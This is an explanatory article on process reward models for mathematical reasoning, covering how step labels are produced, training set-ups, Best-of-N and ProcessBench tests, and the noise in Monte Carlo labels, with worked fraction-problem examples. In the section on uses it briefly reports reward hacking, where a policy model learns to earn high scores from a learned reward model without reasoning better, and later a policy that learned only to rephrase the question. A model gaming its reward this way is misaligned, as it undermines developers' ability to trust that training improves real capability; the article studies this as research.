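# Pitfalls in training and evaluating process reward models for mathematical reasoning

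## What process reward models are and how they are built and tested

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model that scores each step of a written solution to a problem, usually in mathematics. Researchers developed PRMs because a language model can make a mistake partway through a solution and continue fluently to the end, and checking the final answer doesn't show where the mistake was. The simpler alternative is an outcome reward model (ORM), which gives the whole solution a single score and learns from whether final answers are right. In both cases another language model, the policy model, writes the solutions.

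A step is one segment of a solution, usually a paragraph ending in a double line break. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that some solutions break lines so often that a step is an incomplete thought, while others put several logical moves in one paragraph.

### A worked example

A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. What is the numerator? The right answer is 14, since 14/35 = 2/5. Suppose the policy model writes the five steps below.

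| Step | Text | Correct? | PRM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let the numerator be x. The denominator is then 3x − 7. | Yes | 0.98 |
| 2 | So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, which gives 5x = 2(3x − 7). | Yes | 0.97 |
| 3 | Expanding the bracket, 5x = 6x − 7. | No | 0.06 |
| 4 | Subtracting 5x from both sides, 0 = x − 7. | Follows from step 3 | 0.11 |
| 5 | The numerator is 7. | No | 0.04 |

The problem comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), but the error and the scores are invented. In step 3, the policy model failed to double the 7. A good PRM gives high scores to steps 1 and 2 and a low score to step 3. An ORM would output one number for the whole solution, say 0.05, and a developer could learn from it only that the answer is probably wrong.

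Step 4 is hard to label because its algebra is valid but it starts from a false equation. Research groups handle such steps differently. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) labelled everything from the first major mistake onward as incorrect, while Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first wrong step. The scores on steps 4 and 5 therefore depend partly on the labelling convention, and the drop at step 3 is the informative part of the column.

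Suppose the policy model makes a second error and writes 0 = x − 14 in step 4. The final answer becomes 14, which is correct. Anyone who grades by final answers will mark the solution correct, and an ORM trained on such grades should score it highly. A PRM that works properly will still give step 3 a low score. Zheng and colleagues found that flawed solutions with correct answers become more common as the problems get harder.

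### Where step labels come from

To train a PRM, developers need many thousands of solutions with a label on each step. There are three usual sources.

The most direct source of step labels is human annotators. Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and the policy model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake, meaning a step that is wrong or that has to be undone before the right solution is reachable. This yielded 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, had annotators mark steps as positive, negative or neutral (neutral covers, for instance, a step that is technically valid but a poor idea). Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They deliberately picked solutions with wrong answers that their current PRM rated highly, because the PRM had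 to be mistaken about at least one step in each, so the solutions are not a random sample.

Monte Carlo estimation replaces the annotators with sampling. If a language model completes the solution above eight times from the end of step 2, and seven of the completions reach 14, the soft label for step 2 is 7/8, the share that succeeded. The hard label is either 1 or 0, and under the common rule one success is enough for a 1. If none of eight completions from the end of step 3 reach 14, both labels for step 3 are 0. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) labelled about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to competition problems this way in *Math-Shepherd*. The method needs a known final answer for each problem and a good deal of computing.

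The sampling estimates the value of a partial solution, which is the probability that a given policy model reaches the right final answer when it continues from that point. The method works because value often goes along with correctness, but the two are not the same, and value changes with the model that continues the solution.

The remaining source of labels is a general language model used as a judge, which developers prompt to go through a solution and identify which step is wrong. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family to judge 860,000 solutions. A judge assesses the step itself rather than its chance of leading to a correct answer, but it can mislabel steps when it gets the mathematics wrong.

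There are less common sources too. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes FoVer, a project that takes its labels from formal verification tools, which check logical statements mechanically. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses models that route each piece of text to a few of many internal sub-networks, and turns the routing pattern into a confidence score for each step.

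### The usual training set-up

Developers normally start from a language model that is already good at mathematics. Its last layer converts the model's internal state into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers replace this layer with a small classification head, which converts the internal state into one number. In Zhang and colleagues' models, the head has two linear layers. The model runs once over the problem and the solution, and the head's output at the last token of each step is that step's score. In this design, the score for step 3 depends only on the problem and steps 1 to 3.

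With hard labels, the standard training objective is cross-entropy:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\right]$$

Here K is the number of labelled steps, $y_i$ is 1 if step i has a positive label and 0 otherwise, and $r_i$ is the PRM's score, between 0 and 1. In the example, step 3 has the label 0, so a score of 0.06 adds −log(0.94), about 0.06, to the loss, while a score of 0.9 would add −log(0.1), about 2.3. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total. For soft labels, Zhang and colleagues used the squared difference between score and label instead. They also dropped every step after the first one labelled wrong, so that the PRM was not trained on cases like step 4.

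Some groups don't add a new head. Lightman and colleagues trained the model to predict a single token after each step, representing the verdict on that step, and used the token's probability as the score. ORMs work in much the same way, but their labels are easier to get because a program compares each final answer with the reference. The prediction at the last token of the solution is the score for the whole solution.

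A newer kind of PRM writes out its reasoning before it scores a step. It checks the step in ordinary language and ends with a verdict, and the score is the probability of the word "correct". Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained such a model on 1,000 written checks, keeping only those whose verdicts matched the human labels in PRM800K. It located errors better than a conventional PRM they trained from the same base model on all of PRM800K. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, also give the model its own verdicts on earlier steps and the text of later ones, arguing that a step that looks odd may prove sound once the solution uses it. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model writes out its reasoning and labels every step, although training rewards it only for predicting whether the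 whole solution is correct.

### Two kinds of test

The older test is Best-of-N. For each test problem, the policy model writes N solutions, and the PRM scores every step of each. An aggregation rule turns the step scores into one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, while Wang and colleagues take the lowest. The tester keeps the highest-scoring solution to each problem, checks its final answer, and reports the share of problems answered correctly.

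That share is hard to interpret without two other figures. The baseline is majority voting, which takes the most frequent final answer among the N solutions and uses no reward model. The ceiling is pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions has the right answer. Suppose that of eight solutions to the fraction problem, five end in 7 and three in 14. Majority voting then gives 7, which is wrong. Best-of-8 succeeds if the PRM gives its highest score to one of the three solutions that end in 14. The problem counts toward pass@8 whichever solution the PRM picks. If all eight had ended in 7, no reward model could have helped, because it can only choose from the solutions the policy model has written.

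This test does not check the steps, so a PRM gets full credit for choosing a flawed solution with a correct answer.

The other kind of test measures whether a PRM can locate the first error in a solution. ProcessBench, the best-known version, consists of 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the earliest wrong step, if there was one. A tester can take the PRM's prediction to be the first step that scores below some cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the scores in the table give step 3, which is the correct location. If no step scores below the cut-off, the prediction is that the solution has no error. Zheng and colleagues compute accuracy separately on solutions with an error and on error-free ones, then take the harmonic mean of the two figures, which they report as the F1 score. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a PRM that never flags an error has an F1 of zero,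 even though it is right about every error-free solution.

### What PRMs are for

Best-of-N is a way to solve problems with a PRM as well as to test one. It involves generating several solutions per problem and using the PRM to choose among them. Uesato and colleagues combined this with voting by adding up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and taking the answer with the largest total.

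PRMs can also guide a search while the solution is unfinished. The policy model proposes several next steps, the PRM scores them, and the search continues from the best. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies this idea to writing software tests. In each round, the PRM scores every path and the search keeps the three best.

The third use is in reinforcement learning, which trains the policy model itself to produce more of whatever earns a reward. An outcome reward gives one signal per solution, at the end. Wang and colleagues instead gave a reward after every step. This is appealing because it shows the policy model which part of a long solution to change. However, *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a PRM is a learned model and may be biased, so the policy model can learn to earn high scores without reasoning better (reward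 hacking). A trustworthy check of the final answer is much harder to exploit.

This danger has limited the use of PRMs in training. The developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 tried PRMs early on but dropped them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), they did so because steps are hard to define outside mathematics, the correctness of steps is hard to judge, and PRMs lead to reward hacking. They instead trained DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics with rewards based on the final answer.

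In 2026 much of the new work on step scores concerns agents, language models that act over many turns by browsing, running code or calling other tools. Zhang (2026) explains in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that when a task takes up to a hundred turns, a single reward at the end penalises dozens of good tool calls as much as one bad one. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) applies PRMs to data analysis and cites earlier PRMs for web navigation and software engineering.

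### A short history

Training a model to choose among sampled solutions goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Their verifier would now be called an outcome reward model (ORM). They also released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that most later work uses.

Uesato and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using GSM8K. Without reward models, the two kinds of feedback led to similar final-answer error rates, 22.3% and 23.5%. But when annotators read the solutions with right answers, they found a wrong step in at least 12.4% of those from policy models trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers, against 3.8% for the best method based on step feedback. Surprisingly, the predictions of the study's outcome reward model (ORM) agreed more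 closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on, though Uesato and colleagues warned that this might be specific to GSM8K.

Lightman and colleagues (2023) used MATH, a harder set of competition problems, and found that step labels clearly improved even final-answer accuracy. Choosing among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, their PRM reached 78.2% on 500 held-out problems. It beat both the ORM and majority voting, by a margin that grew with the number of solutions. The two reward models had been trained on very different data, so the researchers added a smaller experiment that varied only the kind of label, with the large PRM supplying the labels in place of annotators, and step labels again gave better results.

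Most groups could not collect human labels on this scale. Math-Shepherd, published at the end of 2023, removed that obstacle by generating labels automatically. Reinforcement learning with its step scores raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% using an ORM's scores. Training PRMs on Monte Carlo labels and evaluating them by Best-of-N both became common practice.

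In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team compared PRMs trained on their own Monte Carlo labels, on an LLM judge's labels for the same solutions, and on the human labels in PRM800K. They tested how well each PRM picked solutions with right answers and how well it located errors. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels was the best of the three at picking solutions and the worst at locating errors, and the PRM trained on human labels showed the reverse.

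## Labelling steps by sampling completions: what the estimate measures and where it errs

The way Monte Carlo labels are produced largely explains why the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on them was good at picking solutions but bad at locating errors.

### The procedure

Monte Carlo labelling starts with a problem whose final answer is known, a written solution to that problem, and a language model that finishes partial solutions (the completing model).

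1. Split the solution into steps.
2. For each step, give the completing model the problem and the solution up to the end of that step. Sample k completions, each running to a final answer.
3. Compare each final answer with the known one and count the successes.
4. Label the step, with either the share of successes (soft label) or a 1 for any success and a 0 for none (hard label).
5. Keep the labels up to and including the first 0, and drop every later step.

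After the first error, according to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the meaning of "correct" may become ambiguous.

Wang and colleagues established this approach in Math-Shepherd. They defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", so a step's success rate was its quality by definition, though they acknowledged that this definition allows some noise. They sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and used a third model, LLemma-7B, to write eight completions from every step. Zhang and colleagues used the same method on about 500,000 problems, with six to eight solutions per problem and eight completions per step.

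Labelling steps this way takes a lot of computation. In *Beyond the First Error* (2025), sampling eight completions for each of nearly a million steps took about 23,040 A100 GPU-hours, or roughly 80 seconds of GPU time per step, even though the model generating the completions had only 7 billion parameters.

### Searching for the first error

Much of this computation goes to steps that are discarded under the last instruction. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by searching for the first error directly. Its algorithm, OmegaPRM, takes a solution with a wrong answer and samples completions from its midpoint. If any completion reaches the correct answer, the first half counts as correct and the search moves to the second half. If none does, the error is probably in the first half. The search keeps halving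 the remaining steps until one is left.

One of their illustrations uses a solution with eight steps. A quarter of the completions from step 4 succeed, so the search moves on to step 6, where half succeed, and then to step 7, where none do. Step 7 is therefore the first error, and the search has sampled from three steps rather than eight. With M steps and k completions per sampled step, the number of completions grows as k log M instead of kM. A 16-step solution with eight completions per sampled step needs 32 completions rather than 128.

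OmegaPRM also keeps its completions. Each one is a new solution that shares its opening with the old one, so the algorithm can search it for errors in turn, and the solutions to a problem grow into a tree. It gives priority to completions that end in a wrong answer although most others from the same point end in the right one. These contain mistakes that the model usually avoids, and Luo and colleagues expected a PRM to learn most from them. The priority is

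$$Q = \alpha^{\,1-\hat v}\,\beta^{\,\text{length}/L}$$

where $\hat v$ is the success rate at the starting point and the length is in tokens. With their settings (α = 0.5, β = 0.9, L = 500), a wrong 500-token completion scores 0.83 if seven of eight completions from its starting point succeeded, and 0.49 if only one did. A second term favours places that the search has seldom visited.

With the same amount of compute, Luo and colleagues got 15 million labels from OmegaPRM, 75 times the 200,000 they got from labelling every step in turn. They trained on a random 1.5 million of these. Many of the OmegaPRM labels come from solutions that share their opening steps, so they probably carry less information than the same number from separate solutions. Gemini Pro's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4% when the PRM weighted a vote among 64 solutions, but an unweighted vote reached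 67.2%, so the weighting added 2.2 percentage points.

The binary search is reliable only if its checks are correct, and in practice some are wrong. However, it makes fewer checks than labelling each step in turn, so it has fewer chances to mistake a correct step for an error. Suppose a solution has 16 steps, only the last is wrong, and completions from any of the first 15 succeed 30% of the time. Eight completions from a correct step will then all fail about 6% of the time. Labelling each step in turn runs that risk 15 times and has a 59% chance of placing the error too early, while the binary search runs it four times and has a 21% chance. The binary search can, however, miss errors that the completing model repairs. If step 2 is wrong but one completion from step 8 gets back to the right answer, the search moves to the second half and never tests step 2.

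### A success rate is not a verdict on the step

In the fraction problem, the right numerator is 14, but the policy model has wrongly expanded a bracket to get 5x = 6x − 7. A completing model that continues from this equation will reach 7. But it may then check its answer, find that the fraction is 7/14 rather than 2/5, go back to fix the bracket, and reach 14. One such completion out of eight is enough to give the wrong step a hard label of 1 (a false acceptance). A correct step can also get a 0 because the completing model makes a mistake in all eight attempts (a false rejection).

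Both happen because the procedure estimates a step's value rather than its correctness. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a PRM trained on such labels therefore learns to predict how well the completing model would do, and that model makes mistakes.

The labels also depend on which model writes the completions. A stronger model succeeds more often from correct steps, which reduces false rejections, but it may also be better at repairing wrong steps, which increases false acceptances. Suppose a weak model succeeds 5% of the time from a correct step and 2% of the time from a wrong one, while a strong model succeeds 50% and 30% of the time. With eight completions per step, the weak model rejects the correct step about two times in three and accepts the wrong step 15% of the time. The strong model almost never rejects the correct step, but it accepts the wrong one 94% of the time.

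*Beyond the First Error* notes that models that reflect on their own work make wrong steps look right, because they habitually go back and correct themselves. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats the resulting overestimation as a separate kind of noise to correct. This habit was rarer in the models that Wang and colleagues used in 2023, so evidence about label quality from that period may not apply to models that reflect.

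Zhang and colleagues mixed solutions from 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter models, and had a model of the corresponding size complete each one. Because the labels depend on the model that does the completing, two identical partial solutions could get different labels if models of different sizes had written them.

### How often the labels are wrong

If a single completion succeeds with probability r, and the completions are independent, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is

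$$P(\text{accept}) = 1-(1-r)^k$$

The table gives this chance for a few values. The formula does not depend on whether the step is correct, so the same row applies to a correct step on a hard problem and to a wrong step that the model sometimes repairs.

| Success rate r | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 8% | 15% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 34% | 56% | 81% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 57% | 81% | 97% |
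| 0.3 | 76% | 94% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With eight completions, a correct step with r = 0.05 gets a 0 about 66% of the time, and a wrong step with r = 0.3 gets a 1 about 94% of the time. Sampling more completions reduces the first error but increases the second. At r = 0.05, moving from 8 to 32 completions cuts the share of correct steps that get a 0 from 66% to 19%, but raises the share of wrong steps that get a 1 from 34% to 81%.

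The risk of a false rejection also accumulates over a solution. If all ten steps are correct and r is 0.3 throughout, the chance that at least one is falsely rejected is 1 − 0.942¹⁰, or about 45%. This is pessimistic, since r usually rises as a correct solution nears its end. If r climbs evenly from 0.3 at the first step to 1 at the last, the chance falls to about 9%. A false rejection also removes every later step of the solution from the training data.

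When the completing model also wrote the solution and the solution has the right answer, the rest of the solution after any step is a successful completion from that step. Counting it would set every hard label in the solution to 1. This would remove the false rejections, but it would also make it impossible to flag a wrong step in a solution with a right answer.

Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, by hand. With four completions per step, the hard labels agreed with theirs 86% of the time. As the number of completions grew, the hard labels agreed less often with the human labels, while the soft labels moved closer to them. They suspected that false acceptances caused the drop in agreement, which is consistent with the table.

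The 86% figure is often the most concrete evidence available that Monte Carlo labels are good, and it supports less than it seems to:

- With only 160 steps, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way.
- The completing model in this check was LLaMA2-70B with four completions, whereas the Math-Shepherd training labels came from the much smaller LLemma-7B with eight.
- All the steps came from grade-school problems, although most of the Math-Shepherd solutions are to competition problems, where correct steps should fail more often.
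- The completing model had trained on the questions. When Wang and colleagues removed the 160 steps' questions from a completing model's training data, its labels became markedly worse.

Overall agreement also doesn't show how the labelling errors are distributed. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 steps are correct with r = 0.3 and 100 are wrong with r = 0.05. With eight completions per step, about 52 of the correct steps and 66 of the wrong ones get a label of 0. The labels are right 91% of the time, but 44% of the 118 steps that the PRM learns to treat as errors are correct.

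Negative labels can be very scarce. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset of 3.17 million steps from problems with images, where a step was labelled correct if at least one of 16 completions succeeded. Only 3.57% of the steps had a negative label. They found that positive labels tend to be unreliable for steps with very few successes. Such a step may be labelled correct only because one completion happened to recover from an error, and in training it acts much like an incorrect step with its label flipped.

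They worked out what flipped labels do to training in a simplified model. Let q be the probability that a step is correct according to an ideal PRM, and let η be the probability that its label is flipped. The average squared size of the training signal from the step is then proportional to

$$(1-4\eta)\,q(1-q)+\eta$$

Without flips, only the q(1 − q) term remains, which is largest for steps that are hard to classify. When a quarter of the labels are flipped, that term vanishes, and every step influences the model equally, however much there is to learn from it. The formula assumes that flips are equally likely in both directions. Monte Carlo errors usually aren't, so the formula is more useful for illustrating the effect of flips than for predicting it.

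### Sampling error in soft labels

Soft labels avoid the all-or-nothing rule, but with few completions they are imprecise. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, so the standard error of the label is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{k}}$$

With eight completions, the standard error is about 0.18 at r = 0.5 and 0.16 at r = 0.3. If one step has a true value of 0.7 and another 0.5, estimates from eight completions each will put them in the wrong order 14% of the time and tie them another 14%. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 at r = 0.5 takes 100 completions per step. At the rate in *Beyond the First Error*, labelling a million steps this way would take about 288,000 processor hours.

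Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, looked for a way to make the estimate more precise with less computation. They prove that the success rate is the most precise unbiased estimate of value available from the completions at a single step, so any improvement requires further information. They get this from the next step. The value of a partial solution is the average value of all the next steps the model might write, so completions from the next step also provide information about the current one. They take a weighted average of the success rates at the two steps, which stays unbiased and is more precise as long as the possible next steps don't differ too much in value.

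In a simulation, this made eight completions about as precise as ten. At r = 0.5, the standard error falls from 0.18 to 0.16 without extra samples. The effect on trained PRMs was uneven. When PRMs chose among 32 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, accuracy rose from 23.6% to 25.8% for one built on a DeepSeek model but stayed at 29.0% for one built on a Qwen model.

Sun and colleagues attribute the error in Monte Carlo labels to variance rather than bias. That is true if the labels are meant to estimate a step's value, but as estimates of correctness they are also biased. A wrong step that the model repairs 30% of the time has a true value of 0.3, so a more precise estimate brings its label closer to 0.3, not to 0. Averaging a step's estimate with the next step's can also obscure where a solution goes wrong. Suppose a correct step has seven successes out of eight completions and the wrong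 step after it has none. With a weight of 0.1 on the next step, one of the settings they tried, the correct step's label drops from 0.88 to 0.79 because of the error in the next step.

It is also possible to summarise the same completions differently. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, start from the fact that reinforcement learning usually penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, and derive a step score that takes this into account. For completions that are simply right or wrong, it comes to

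$$\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\left(1-\hat r+\hat r e^{\eta}\right)$$

where $\hat r$ is the share that succeeded and η is now a setting that the developer chooses. When η is close to 0, the score is almost the same as the soft label. When η is very large, it approaches 1 for any step with at least one success, as the hard label does. Their PRMs picked solutions slightly better than PRMs trained on either kind of label, by 2 to 3 points on MATH. But the score depends on nothing except the success rate, so it cannot tell a repaired wrong step from a difficult correct one.

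### Correctness, value or progress?

Giving a high score to a wrong step that later steps repair is a labelling error only if the PRM is supposed to judge correctness. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that a PRM shouldn't judge correctness when it is used for search and reinforcement learning, because the aim there is to reach right final answers, and a policy model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps on the way. They propose scoring a step by its progress, meaning the value after the step minus the value before it.

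They object to using value itself because it credits a step with what earlier steps have achieved. They illustrate this with beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps a fixed number of the best. A step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 can survive while a step that raises it by 0.20 drops out, because the first step started from a better position.

The fraction problem gives a small example. Suppose a search is comparing the three next steps below, with invented values.

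| Solution so far | Next step | Correct? | Value before | Value after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x = 6x − 14 | "We are looking for x." | Yes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2/5 = 4/10 = 6/15 | "Let the fraction be 2k/5k, so 5k = 6k − 7." | Yes | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.40 |
| 5x = 6x − 14 | "So x = −14." | No | 0.90 | 0.75 | −0.15 |

The first two steps tie on correctness. Value ranks "We are looking for x" higher, although it adds nothing, while progress ranks the 2k/5k step higher. The step in the last row keeps a high value because its sign error is easy to catch by substituting back. A search that keeps the two steps with the highest value would keep the empty step and the wrong one, and drop the only step that makes progress. Setlur and colleagues add a multiple of progress to value. With a multiple of 1, the three steps score 0.90, 1.10 and 0.60.

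Progress, like value, depends on which model completes the solution. Setlur and colleagues call this model the prover and argue that it should differ from the policy model. In reinforcement learning, rewarding the policy model's own progress leads to the same updates as rewarding final answers alone, because standard algorithms already compute that progress. A very weak prover fails from any step and a very strong one succeeds from any step, so progress measured with either is almost zero throughout. When the researchers used a strong prover's value as the reward, the policy model learned only to rephrase the question. A good prover clearly separates the policy model's steps without ranking them too differently from the policy model itself.

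A simple way to get a stronger prover is to let the policy model try k times and count a success if any attempt is right. This prover's value is 1 − (1 − r)^k, which is also the probability of accepting a step under the hard-label rule. A hard label is therefore a single noisy estimate of that value, and the earlier table shows how the value changes as k grows. For two next steps with r = 0.1 and r = 0.3, the gap in value is 0.20 with one attempt, 0.42 with four, and 0.03 with 32. In Setlur and colleagues' searches with a 2-billion-parameter model, four attempts worked better than either two or 32. For a 27-billion-parameter policy model, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than the 27-billion-parameter model itself, so strength alone didn't determine which prover worked best.

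Progress is harder to estimate than value because it is the difference between two noisy estimates. With eight completions at each of two steps around r = 0.5, its standard error is 0.25, which is more than the improvement of 0.20 in the beam-search example. Setlur and colleagues train models to predict progress, which averages out some of the noise. They also tested how to divide a fixed sampling budget. Covering more solutions gave better results when the budget was small, while taking more completions per step was better when it was large.

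They report gains in final-answer accuracy over outcome reward models of more than 8% in search and more than 6% in reinforcement learning. Final-answer accuracy is the right measure for their purpose, but it doesn't show whether the scores locate errors.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) explicitly treats the scores partway through a response as value estimates. Ordinary reward models learn to score only the end of a response, and their earlier outputs are mostly noise. Nikulkov adds two training penalties, one for differences between each intermediate score and the final score, and one for jumps between neighbouring scores. Each intermediate score then approximates the expected final score from that point. When a response listed Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the score fell sharply at the mistake and partly recovered as the later numbers came out right.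 Nikulkov notes that such a score depends on the model that continues the response and is "not intrinsic prefix quality".

A model trained this way, with only final-answer labels, reached an average F1 of 44.9 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution. This was the best result among the compared methods that use no step labels. A PRM trained on step labels scored 78.3, but it had 72 billion parameters to the first model's 8 billion and started from a model specialised in mathematics, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the training target.

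Zhang and colleagues insist that a PRM should judge correctness, but they concede in an appendix that a search that always takes the step most likely to be correct may still not get closer to a solution. For that reason, they consider value models particularly well suited to search, and they suggest combining the two kinds of score.

The targets differ most when errors cancel. When the policy model miscopies 0 = x − 7 as 0 = x − 14 in the fraction problem, the value jumps from near 0 to near 1, so the miscopied line scores as the best step in the solution by either value or progress. That score is harmless to someone who only needs the correct answer, 14, but wrong for someone who wants to know whether the reasoning holds.

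## Checking, filtering and repairing step labels

A developer who wants a PRM to judge correctness has to check Monte Carlo labels against something other than final answers. A language model or a person can read the step, or a program can check it if the problem has steps that a program can verify.

### Comparing label sources

To compare label sources, Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each set of labels. Qwen2-Math models generated the 860,000 solutions that received both Monte Carlo and judge labels. Qwen2.5-Math models generated the completions for the Monte Carlo labels, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the judge. The human labels came from PRM800K, excluding problems that appear in the tests. The team also trained a PRM on the public Math-Shepherd labels.

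| Labels | Samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

None of these PRMs picked answers better than majority voting, which reached 66.2%. Best-of-8 ranks the Qwen team's three sources of step labels in the opposite order to ProcessBench, partly because best-of-8 doesn't check the steps.

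The differences in F1 are largest on hard problems. ProcessBench takes its solutions from four problem sets. GSM8K is the easiest, and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH are much harder. The next table gives the two accuracies used to compute F1.

| Labels | GSM8K, with error | GSM8K, error-free | OlympiadBench, with error | OlympiadBench, error-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Qwen team) | 62.3% | 91.2% | 12.7% | 41.3% |
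| Judge | 44.0% | 99.0% | 24.7% | 97.1% |
| Human | 53.1% | 95.3% | 35.7% | 87.3% |

The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels was the best of the three on grade-school problems, but it flagged an error in 59% of the olympiad solutions that had none. We would expect this if many correct steps on hard problems were labeled as errors in its training data. The Math-Shepherd PRM, also trained on Monte Carlo labels, passed 94% of the error-free olympiad solutions but located the error in only 7% of the flawed ones. So we can't assume that a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels will err in a particular direction.

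Only the comparison between Monte Carlo and judge labels isolates the effect of the labels, because the problems and solutions were the same. The human set differs in several other ways:

- It has fewer samples. (PRM800K contains only 75,000 solutions, so the 264,000 samples presumably include partial ones.)
- All its problems come from MATH.
- OpenAI's models wrote the solutions, and the selection favoured wrong ones that had fooled a PRM, so the errors are unusually convincing.
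- Human experts also marked the errors in ProcessBench, so a PRM trained on human labels may have learned a more similar idea of what counts as an error.

The ten-point lead over the judge's labels is more impressive because the smaller dataset and narrower range of problems should have been handicaps. However, the convincing errors may have helped. To separate these effects, people would have to label a sample of the same 860,000 solutions.

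### Consensus filtering

The Qwen team then combined the two automatic methods. Consensus filtering treats each solution as follows:

1. Monte Carlo estimation places the first error at the first step from which all eight completions fail. If there is no such step, it reports no error.
2. The judge goes through the solution and names the first wrong step, or reports none.
3. If the two results match, the solution stays in the training set. Otherwise the developers discard it.

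In the fraction problem, if one completion corrects the wrongly expanded bracket in step 3, Monte Carlo estimation will place the error later or miss it. If a judge correctly marks step 3 as the error, the two labels disagree and the filter discards the solution.

About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained after filtering. The PRM trained on them did much better on ProcessBench than the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels. Best-of-8 accuracy hardly changed. At this scale, filtering shortened training but gave no clear gain in accuracy over using the judge alone, and labelling took more compute because each solution needed both methods.

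The PRM that the team eventually released is better evidence for filtering. This 7-billion-parameter model was trained on a larger filtered set and reached an average F1 of 73.5, while the 72-billion-parameter judge scored 61.2 when prompted to find the errors itself. On flawed Omni-MATH solutions, the PRM located 55% of the errors and the judge 37%, so the PRM did more than imitate the judge. But the comparison between filtering and using judge labels alone covers only the 860,000 solutions, so it's unclear how much of the PRM's success came from filtering and how much from having more data.

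### Hard labels, soft labels and the threshold

Zhang and colleagues also labelled 3 million samples with eight completions per step, filtered them down to 1.5 million, and trained PRMs on both sets with hard and with soft labels. Before filtering, the two kinds of label gave similar results, as they had in an earlier trial on unfiltered data, where both gave an average F1 of 40.2. Filtering improved the results with both kinds, but hard labels were then clearly better on both ProcessBench and Best-of-8.

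They say that noise had masked the difference. Soft labels also penalize correct steps. If three of eight completions from a correct step succeed, the PRM learns to score it 0.375, which makes correct and incorrect steps harder to tell apart. Another reason is probably that filtering checks where the first error is, which is all a hard label records, but leaves the success rates of earlier steps unchanged. Soft labels therefore still measure value, with the sampling error of eight completions.

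The team also tried stricter rules for hard labels on the unfiltered 3 million samples, raising the threshold from 1/8 to 7/8 in increments of 1/8. Results on both tests got worse as the threshold rose, and the any-success rule worked best.

This may seem odd, because positive labels that rest on one or two successes are the least reliable ones. But a stricter rule doesn't remove those labels. It turns them into negative labels, and many of the steps are correct. Take the earlier example of 900 correct steps with a success rate of 0.3 and 100 wrong steps with a success rate of 0.05:

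| Successes needed out of 8 | Steps labelled correct | Share of these that are wrong | Steps labelled wrong | Share of these that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 882 | 3.8% | 118 | 44% |
| 2 | 676 | 0.8% | 324 | 71% |

Requiring a second success before labelling a step correct removes 28 wrong steps from the positive labels but adds 178 correct steps to the negative ones. A developer could instead exclude steps with few successes from training, but the threshold experiment only compared labelling them correct with labelling them wrong.

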